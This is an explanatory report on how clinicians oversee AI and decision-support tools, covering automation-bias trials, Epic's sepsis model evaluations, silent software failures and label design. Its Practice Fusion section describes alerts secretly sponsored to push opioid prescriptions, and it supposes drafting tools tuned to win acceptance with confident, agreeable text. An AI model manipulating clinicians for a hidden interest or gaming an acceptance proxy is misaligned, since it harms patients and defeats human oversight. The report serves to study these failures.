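All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the exercise cannot show how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves. Four bad drafts out of 18 may also be a higher rate than a good tool produces. The researchers suspect that the doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. If so, people would probably check a more reliable tool even less.

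A more reliable tool could still be safer overall, even if doctors miss a larger share of its errors. If 22% of drafts contain an error and doctors miss 65% of the errors, about 14% of messages are sent with an error. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, but doctors have become so complacent that they miss 95% of them, fewer than 1% of messages are sent with an error. Patients are much better off in the second case, but the doctor's review contributes almost nothing to their safety. They depend on the quality of the drafts, which the doctor who signs them is poorly placed to measure.

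Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors at a large rural health system. As its title indicates, doctors who catch mistakes in AI drafts can lose some of the time the drafts were supposed to save.

### Trials with wrong advice from language models

Randomised trials can separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of a case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions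 for three of the cases.

Blinded reviewers gave doctors who received flawed suggestions an average score of 73%, compared with 85% for the other doctors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

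The result extends beyond language models. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce that loss.

Every participant in the Pakistani trial had the training, so the trial cannot show whether training helps. The control group received good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the loss of that advice with the harm done by the bad advice.

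Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this second problem in a Spanish simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly chose which consultations came with live suggestions from an AI assistant. In the others, the assistant ran out of the doctor's sight, so the researchers could count how often a doctor made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

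After adjustment, doctors who could not see the AI's wrong suggestion made the same error in 39% of consultations. When they could see it, the figure was 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 39% is the more useful number because it shows that many errors that look like automation bias are errors the doctor would have made anyway. A case that misleads a model often misleads a doctor too, and then the doctor's review cannot do much good, even if she thinks independently.

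Overall, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included a correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, though the comparison group could not look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also found both benefit and harm in a study of 46 dermatology doctors, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered a question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Doctors who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer 65% of the time, but much less often if they thought a cited source supported the model. Unlike the doctors in this study, a doctor who opens a ready-made draft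 may not have formed a view before reading it.

Evidence from real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers concluded that doctors had not simply adopted the model's text. This is a useful check on the simulations, since doctors may be more careful with real patients. But comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss the few in which a doctor followed a wrong suggestion.

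A later randomised trial tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case showing how three language models from different families had rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. So doctors can use a warning if they get one. But a hospital would have to run the extra models for every recommendation, and the light would stay green whenever those models made the same mistake.

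### Why the same staff ignore alerts

Clinicians override most medication alerts, so they do not simply trust computers too much. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of published studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode about 53%, and that about half of the overrides were appropriate. Both papers are old and concern medication alerts, so the rates for sepsis or deterioration models could be quite different.

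Careful staff can still have a high override rate. A doctor who dismissed every sepsis alert in the earlier example would be right 88% of the time. But she may stop reading the alerts and so dismiss the correct 12% too. This decline in attention when many alerts are irrelevant is called alert fatigue. Alert fatigue also makes the detection problem worse. If she learns the outcome for only one patient in four, she will need more than three years to collect 195 outcomes.

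*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, summarises how human factors researchers distinguish the misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from its disuse, which false alarms often cause. Both can happen on the same ward, and even in the same nurse.

Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and its sepsis model has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, as in the evaluation that Sánchez cites. The model flags 178 patients, of whom 16 or 17 have sepsis, so about nine in ten alerts are false and a nurse soon learns to discount them. Of the 822 patients without an alert, 33 or 34 (about 4%) have sepsis. Without the model, the nurse would have put each patient's risk at 5%, so the lack of an alert should barely reassure her. She doesn't learn this from her daily work, because she remembers the false alerts that waste a few minutes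 of her time, but nobody tells her when a patient who develops sepsis was missed by the model.

Effort probably matters too. It is easier for a nurse to ignore an alert than to stop what she is doing and go to see the patient, and a doctor can accept a drafted note with one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Time pressure on a busy ward might have a similar effect, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

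Doctors also pass up good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts are less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. But they may also resist correct advice. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

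Findings like these have led some to question whether doctors should check AI at all. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article that raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate. That may well be true of written cases, in which somebody has already decided which facts matter. But on a ward, a nurse who can see that a patient looks grey has information the model lacks. A hospital that removed the human check would also need another way to detect when the model had got worse.

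### Whether clinicians know which functions use AI

In the experiments with AI advice, the clinicians knew or believed that an AI was advising them. Clinicians using an electronic health record may not know this. For example, a nurse may see a colour beside a patient's name without knowing that a model produced it. To oversee a tool, clinicians must first know that it is running. *From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that they also need room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to step in.

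The American Hospital Association's survey did not measure how often clinicians fail to recognise AI output in the record system. A better survey would show nurses and doctors screenshots of their own system, ask which items came from a model, and compare the answers with the hospital's list of tools. The screenshots should include some alerts that follow fixed rules, because otherwise a nurse who assumes that everything on the screen is AI would get a perfect score.

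There is some related evidence on whether clinicians can recognise AI-written text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which 49 healthcare professionals read replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors', so when they attributed a reply to AI, they were right only about 59% of the time. Clinicians who cannot reliably tell from the writing that a model wrote it will have to learn this from the screen or from their training.

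Clinicians might also trust advice more when it appears inside the record than elsewhere, because it sits beside lab results they rely on every day and its presence implies that the hospital has approved it. The advice also tends to arrive before they have made up their minds. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

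On the other hand, the record is where doctors see the alerts they have learned to dismiss. A doctor who opens a separate program to ask a question may take the answer more seriously than another box on a crowded screen. It is plausible that advice gains trust from being in the record, but the trials by Cusacovich and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues did not test this, because each showed its advice in only one setting. A fair test would randomly assign doctors to see identically worded advice, some of it wrong, at the same point in the visit, either in the record or in a separate window. If the doctors who saw it in the record followed more of the wrong advice, that would be good evidence that placing it there led them to trust it too much.

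## Failures that went unnoticed

Unlike the researchers in the experiments with planted errors, hospitals don't know in advance which suggestions are wrong. A faulty score or alert can stay in use for years, partly because each clinician sees too few cases to recognise a pattern. Some of the best-documented failures involved fixed rules and simple formulas, not machine learning, but they still matter for AI because a learned model inside the record depends on the same codes, data feeds and companies.

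### A weak sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic's first sepsis model was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against what had happened to their own patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted a patient as flagged if the score reached 6. The counts they published are enough to fill in the whole table:

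| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or higher | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It correctly left 29,775 of the other 35,903 alone, a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so the positive predictive value is

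$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.33 \times 0.066}{0.33 \times 0.066 + 0.17 \times 0.934} \approx 0.12$$

which matches 843 out of 6,971. A nurse who picked patients at random would have been right 6.6% of the time, so an alert did not even double the odds of finding sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported.

Doctors still treated some of the 1,709 patients the model missed, because they often recognise sepsis without an alert. The patients who stood to gain most from the model were the 183 it flagged whom clinicians had not treated in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

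Epic saw those 183 patients as a point in the model's favour. The company replied that the model would probably have identified them when they might otherwise have been missed, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This argument is stronger than it may sound. A nurse would have to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183. At five minutes each, that takes a little over three hours, which many hospitals would gladly accept for a life-threatening condition. But the estimate holds only if she checks the thirty-eighth patient as carefully as the first.

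Epic also objected to the threshold. It said that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that doctors and ward nurses should have a higher threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also catch fewer than 843 patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen 6 from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Changing the threshold also wouldn't improve the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC already takes every threshold into account.

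Some of the gap between Michigan's figures and Epic's came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when it began. If a doctor starts antibiotics at 10:00 and the score passes 6 at 11:00, an evaluation that ignores timing can count the score as a correct prediction.

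To measure how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and looked for the first sign that a clinician suspected it: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They then evaluated the same model three times, each with an earlier cut-off.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
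|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks good in the first row. In the last row, it ranks patients slightly worse than chance, and its alerts are right about as often as random picks. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". When a doctor thinks her patient has sepsis, she orders a test or a drug. The order enters the record and raises the score, and she receives an alert about something she already suspects.

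The last row may slightly understate the model's performance. Early in a stay the record holds less data, so any model would lose some accuracy, and a doctor may order a lactate test without thinking of sepsis. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had begun sepsis treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. An evaluation that ignores treatment therefore credits the model with many patients whom clinicians had already noticed.

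Epic responded this time by telling Becker's that other organisations had published studies of the model in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and antibiotics arrived about 40 minutes sooner. That is compatible with Kamran and colleagues' results, because an alert with no new information can still prompt a busy team to give antibiotics it was already considering. But a hospital could get the same benefit from a simpler reminder, and would want to know that before relying on the model to find patients nobody suspected of having sepsis.

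### The revised model

Epic released the original model in 2018 and a revised one in 2022. Hospitals can tune the revised model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. For each system, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and examined the false alarms it produced.

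| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged readings for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

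The revised model clearly outperforms the original, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. On predictions made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the revised model's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. It therefore doesn't share the most damaging flaw found in the original, which only repeated what clinicians already suspected.

The last row of the table deserves more attention than the AUCs. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new model in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, that removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%. An emergency nurse could easily be unaware that a newly arrived patient has no reliable score.

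The alerts were also live during the test, which could have made them look more accurate than they were. The researchers' definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and a doctor might order both because of an alert. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to the new model, so this effect was probably small.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Their preprint covers 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the revised model ran silently and without local tuning. When they evaluated one score per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for each correct one. They then checked hour by hour whether a high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours. By this measure, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct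 one.

Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual readings in their four systems and got much better results, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference. The Boston researchers also compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so the model's measured performance did not benefit from most sepsis appearing soon after arrival.

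Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. Suppose a patient's heart races after surgery and sets off a false alert at 08:00. She develops an infection at 13:00 and her score rises again, but the nurse sees no new alert until 16:00. Silencing reduces the number of alerts but can hide the one that mattered. A hospital should test its silencing rule along with its model, because staff experience the two together.

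The evidence has changed practice slowly. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan results became public, more than 100 organisations still used Epic's original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised one, according to Epic's count as reported by Wong and colleagues. Some of those still using the original may have checked it locally and found it good enough.

These tests all measure accuracy, so they cannot show how many patients were harmed because a nurse was reassured by a low score or had stopped reading the alerts by the time a correct one appeared.

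### A reminder that stopped

A fixed rule can fail unnoticed even though anyone with access can read it. One of four failures that Adam Wright and colleagues described in 2016 involved an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system, according to Miliard's *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*. ThinkReliability, a firm that analyses accidents, dates the failure from 2009 to February 2013, when the hospital noticed and fixed it.

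An example with invented code numbers shows why the failure could last so long. Suppose a rule shows a reminder if the medication list contains drug 4021, amiodarone, and there is no thyroid test from the past year. Somebody then renumbers amiodarone as 7730 in the drug dictionary. The software looks for 4021, doesn't find it and shows nothing. No error message appears, because showing nothing is also the correct result for every patient who doesn't take the drug. If existing prescriptions keep the old number until the doctor renews them, the reminders become rarer over several months rather than stopping on one day.

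To notice the failure, a doctor would have had to spot the absence of a reminder she was not expecting. A doctor who knew about the alert might have been worse off than if she had never had it, because she could reasonably have relied on it to remind her about the yearly thyroid test. The harm is also hard to reconstruct, because a patient who was never tested has no abnormal result on file. An underactive thyroid causes tiredness, which the patient and her doctor may attribute to her heart.

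Wright and colleagues found that another of the hospital's alerts, for lead screening in children, had stopped after someone accidentally edited the rule. They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had seen at least one decision-support malfunction, and about two-thirds saw one every year. The sample is small, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to respond, but the survey also missed any malfunctions that nobody noticed.

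A learned model can lose an input in the same way, and the failure may be harder to notice. A rule that loses its only drug code stops producing alerts, which anyone counting alerts can see. But when a model loses one of sixty inputs, the software fills in a typical value and continues to produce plausible scores for every patient.

### Heart-risk scores with missing diagnoses

Errors affecting a risk score used by British family doctors went unnoticed for about seven years. The score, QRISK2, estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and doctors use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The company TPP built QRISK2 into its record system, SystmOne. QRISK2 used Read 2 codes for diagnoses and SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so TPP needed a table to translate between them. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients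 affected* (2016) reports that, according to TPP, some codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and the translation added further errors.

Suppose a patient has rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of heart disease, but the translation table has no match for the code for it in her record. The calculator uses the correct formula but treats her as someone without arthritis, so it gives a risk of 8% instead of 11%. England's guidelines recommend statins above 10% if lifestyle changes are not enough, so her doctor doesn't mention them.

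Geddes explained in *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, a letter from NHS England to doctors, that the scores were unreliable when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the record. This automatic entry is the convenience that makes integration attractive. Doctors got the right score if they cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or if they used QRISK2 online, but most had no reason to do either.

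According to the letter, scores could have been wrong since 2009, and TPP identified the errors in April 2016. The company asked doctors to stop using the calculator while it investigated. By 9 June, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, MHRA (2016), had announced that the problem was fixed. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

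The MHRA judged the overall risk to patients to be low. Some scores had been too high and others too low, but TPP said that most of the differences were small and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their doctor again. If a handful means four patients per practice, the total is more than 10,000.

It may be impossible to count the affected patients precisely. The corrected scores used patients' current data, so a rise from 9% to 12% might mean that the 2011 score was wrong or simply that the patient was five years older. For patients who had taken statins because their score was too high, nobody could now calculate what their risk would have been without treatment, because the statins had lowered their cholesterol. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this uncertainty to those patients and let them choose between continuing the drug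 and trying a period without it.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

A tool can also run into trouble when its patients change, even if its inputs and formula stay the same. Epic's original sepsis model was built before COVID-19, which can cause the same fever, fast breathing and low oxygen as bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, 9% of patients (953 of 10,159) had an alert on a typical day. Three weeks after, when the hospitals had sent many patients home or postponed their operations, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634).

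Part of that rise was unrelated to the model, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the patients missing from the wards would have had an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would have made only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than before.

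The increase in alerts does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Sepsis and other organ failure were more common, and a larger share of alerts can be correct when a condition becomes more common. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy. They point out that even a correct alert could mislead, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. A nurse who follows a sepsis checklist starts antibiotics, which do not treat viral infections.

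Unlike the other failures, this one came to light quickly. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that they were getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The nurses noticed the workload, but it took researchers with a database to establish that the same model had already had a positive predictive value of 12% on Michigan's patients in 2018 and 2019.

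If the pandemic had lowered the scores, or the hospital had bought thermometers that read half a degree low, the nurses would have received fewer alerts and had nothing to report. Staff complaints are therefore a poor way to detect drift that reduces staff workload, though they are useful when drift increases it.

### Health costs in place of health needs

In all of these cases, someone could have found the fault by comparing the tool's output with its stated purpose. A fault is harder to find when the tool meets its target but the target is wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm, affecting millions of people, of a kind that health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs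 of uncontrolled illness.

The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost. That seems a reasonable stand-in for illness, because sick people generally need more care, and a health system has exact figures for cost and no such figure for sickness. But cost also depends on whether people get the care they need. Two invented patients with equally severe diabetes and heart failure show the effect:

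| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist visits last year | 8 | 2 |
| Cost last year | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| Predicted cost next year | $15,000 | $7,000 |
| Offered extra help (above $10,000) | Yes | No |

Patient B lives two bus rides from the clinic and cannot take time off work. The prediction that her care will cost $7,000 next year may be correct. She needs the help at least as much as Patient A does, but the programme leaves her out because she has already had too little care. Black patients in the United States are more often in her position, so an algorithm can disadvantage them without using race as an input.

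A developer who tested this algorithm in the usual way, by comparing predicted costs with actual costs, could have obtained excellent results. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' health. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That is a measure of lost opportunity. Estimating the number of avoidable hospital admissions or deaths would also require knowing how much the extra help benefits patients. The patients who missed out had little chance to complain, since few would have known that a selection had taken place.

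### An opioid alert with a paying sponsor

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its record system for free and earned money from advertising and from drug companies, which paid it for clinical decision support. In *Practice Fusion, Inc. Admits to Kickback Scheme Aimed at Increasing Opioid Prescriptions*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for Vermont announced in 2020 that the company would pay $145 million, including the largest criminal fine in the state's history, to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

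The best-known alert concerned pain. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*, Practice Fusion signed a contract with an opioid company on 1 March 2016 and received about $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion had told the company to expect this increase. Drug companies helped set the criteria for when doctors saw an alert, and the Justice Department said the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. According to DocWire News, Practice Fusion sometimes let drug companies draft the wording.

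The Justice Department did not name the opioid company. *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Zimmerman's commentary for a bioethics site, identifies it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and puts the number of opioid-related alerts at 230 million between 2016 and 2019. If that number and the payment figure are both right, the sponsor paid less than half a cent per alert.

The alert could mislead doctors without telling them anything false. It presented opioids as a pain treatment on the same footing as exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy and milder painkillers, which had better evidence behind them. A doctor who saw that list inside the patient's record would naturally assume it summarised medical guidance. She could disagree with the list, but she couldn't see that the maker of one option had paid for it to be included.

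Federal investigators uncovered the arrangement, which doctors who used the software apparently had not discovered. Sponsored alerts of various kinds had run from 2014 to 2019. DocWire News reports that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing the alerts, but that doesn't establish how many they would have written anyway. Comparing similar doctors with and without the alert could give an estimate, though it would count prescriptions rather than addictions or overdoses.

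The alert worked as designed. It appeared at the intended time to the intended doctors, and its sponsor expected it to increase prescriptions. A hospital that monitored it only for errors and uptime would have found no problem.

### How drafting tools could fail in the same ways

Generative features use the same record and come from some of the same companies, so each of these faults has a plausible counterpart in drafted text. For example, a tool that reads the medication list through a faulty translation table could write a discharge summary that leaves out a drug. This omission would be harder to notice than an empty diabetes box in a calculator, because a paragraph can read well with a sentence missing.

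Drafting tools can have the wrong-target problem too. A developer could tune its tool to raise the acceptance rate, the figure that Providence reported, and so treat acceptance as a proxy for accuracy, just as cost was used as a proxy for illness. Doctors would probably accept more drafts that are short, confident and match what they already think.

A hidden interest could do the most damage through suggested orders. Oracle's tool completes an order using the organisation's preferences, which somebody has to write. If a drug company could pay to influence those preferences, as Practice Fusion's sponsors paid to influence alerts, its product would appear as a completed order, and the doctor would have less to read and question than with a list of options.

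Such faults would also be harder to count than incorrect sepsis alerts, which can eventually be identified from a database. To find an omission in a note, somebody has to compare the note with the recording or the chart, and the hospital may no longer have the recording.

### What a label could have exposed

In some of these failures, somebody knew facts from the beginning that clinicians could have learned from a visible label. In other cases, nobody knew about the fault until they measured it, so even a label that included everything known at the time would have been wrong or left the fault out.

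| Failure | What a truthful label could have shown | What measurement could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's original sepsis model | That treatment orders were among its inputs | How few alerts were correct, and how few came before treatment |
| Amiodarone reminder | Nothing useful: the description of the rule remained accurate | Alerts per month falling towards zero |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Nothing useful: the formula was the published one | Different scores for the same patient in SystmOne and online |
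| Sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | That the model's data came from before the pandemic | The doubling in the share of patients with alerts, and whether those alerts were correct |
| Care-management algorithm | That it predicted cost | The difference in health between Black and White patients with equal scores |
| Practice Fusion's pain alert | Who paid for it | A rise in opioid prescriptions, but not the reason for it |

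Labels would have helped most in the last two cases. If the first had been labelled "Predicts next year's health care costs", a doctor who runs a clinic in a poor neighbourhood might well have seen the problem. She could not have known how large it was, and her hospital would still have needed the audit to decide whether to adjust the programme or abandon it. In the second case, doctors could have understood the label "Sponsored by a manufacturer of opioids" without any statistics. But a company that takes an illegal payment will not disclose it on the alert, so such a label is useful only if an outsider can check it and punish the company if it is false.

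A label on the sepsis model could easily have made things worse. Epic's performance figures looked good because of how it defined sepsis and when it counted a prediction as correct. A nurse who saw a high AUC beside the score would have trusted the model more without having better reason to. A list of the model's inputs would have been more revealing than the AUC. Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that the original model's predictors included antibiotic orders, and an alert doctor might have asked how the model could warn her of sepsis if its score depended partly on her already treating it.

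Clinicians could have read all the documentation for the amiodarone reminder and QRISK2 and been misled by it. Both tools had a clear purpose and logic that a person could follow, and both were correct as documented. But in each case someone had changed a code in a different system, perhaps without knowing that a reminder or a risk score depended on it.

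## How much to tell clinicians: labels, intended use and explanations

A model can work as documented and still harm a patient if a clinician uses it for the wrong decision. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe how easily this can happen in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. A hospital team built a model that estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. They planned to use it to start early conversations about treatment goals and palliative care. During planning, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who goes to intensive care.

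A hospital that used the model's risk scores to ration intensive care beds could turn away the patients who would benefit most. The model learned from patients who had received treatment, so a low score may mean that similar patients usually survive because they go to intensive care. In 2015, Microsoft researchers described a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had survived because their hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

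*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, the paper that tested the mortality model, includes a one-page fact sheet that warns against using the model to choose patients for intensive care or to limit care. Nobody could work out that warning from the score alone, but a doctor who gets an alert at 3 a.m. won't read a page about it. The hospital has to decide which facts the alert shows her, which she can look up, and which it keeps for the people who choose and monitor its models.

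### Five kinds of information

Debates about transparency often treat it as one quantity, but different people need different facts at different times.

| Information | Example | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A model produced this score | Anyone who acts on the output or reads it later | Every time |
| Purpose | It predicts intensive care or death within 24 hours, and is not for allocating beds | Clinicians and the hospital's AI committee | Before first use, and when a patient or decision is unusual |
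| Performance | One alert in five is correct on these wards | Mainly the committee | Before the hospital switches the model on, and after each change |
| Reasons | The breathing rate raised the score | The clinician with the patient | When she decides whether to believe the output |
| Inputs | The white cell count is 32 hours old | The clinician with the patient | When an important value is old or missing |

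Labelling a suggestion as AI-generated takes only a word or two, and without that label clinicians have no reason to look for more information about the model. The word "AI" alone probably won't make them resist a bad suggestion, though. Sendak and colleagues left open what a hospital should do when a model's involvement isn't obvious, such as when its output arrives as a text notification.

The people who build a model can easily leave out its purpose because they already know it. The record system can enforce some limits without any text, for example by not calculating scores for children if nobody has tested the model on them. But it can't stop a doctor from using a valid score for the wrong decision, so the warning about intensive care has to reach her in words.

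Sendak and colleagues point out that an AUC is of no use to a nurse who has just received an alert. The share of alerts that are correct would help her, but only if it was measured at her own hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 22 studies of Epic's tools at 34 sites and found an average AUC of 0.79 for the Deterioration Index and 0.65 for the sepsis model. For every tool, at least 93% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the AUC at a particular hospital could be far from the average.

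Inputs change hourly, so no document written in advance can describe them. The software therefore has to show how old the inputs are alongside the score.

### One alert in three places

Take the invented 75-year-old woman with pneumonia. Once her nurse enters the count of 28 breaths a minute, the 14:15 calculation gives a risk of 17% and a score of 55, enough for an alert. A bare alert to the doctor on call would read "Deterioration: 55". This one uses 20 words:

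> AI estimate: 1 in 6 chance of ICU or death within 24 hours. New: 28 breaths a minute at 13:50.

The doctor now knows what she is looking at. She also sees that the alert depends on a count the nurse has just taken, so she can ring the ward and ask for a second one. If the nurse meant to type 18, the estimate should have been 4%.

The alert has no room for the fact that the white cell count is old or that the software assumed a normal blood pH. Leaving these out of an alert is reasonable, because the doctor will probably examine the patient and order new tests if she is worried. Old inputs matter more when no alert goes out, as when the same patient had a green score of 40 at 14:00. A warning about old data would therefore be more useful in the patient list, where the score could turn grey when an important input is more than four hours old.

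The doctor could open a short panel from the alert:

| | |
|---|---|
| Use it to | Decide which adult ward patients to reassess soon |
| Do not use it to | Choose who gets an intensive care bed, or rule out deterioration |
| Main reasons now | 28 breaths a minute (13:50), oxygen (12:30), white cells 14 (yesterday, 06:00) |
| Missing | Blood pH never measured; the calculation assumes 7.40 |
| On our wards last year | 1 in 5 alerts came before intensive care or death within 24 hours; half of these events had no alert |
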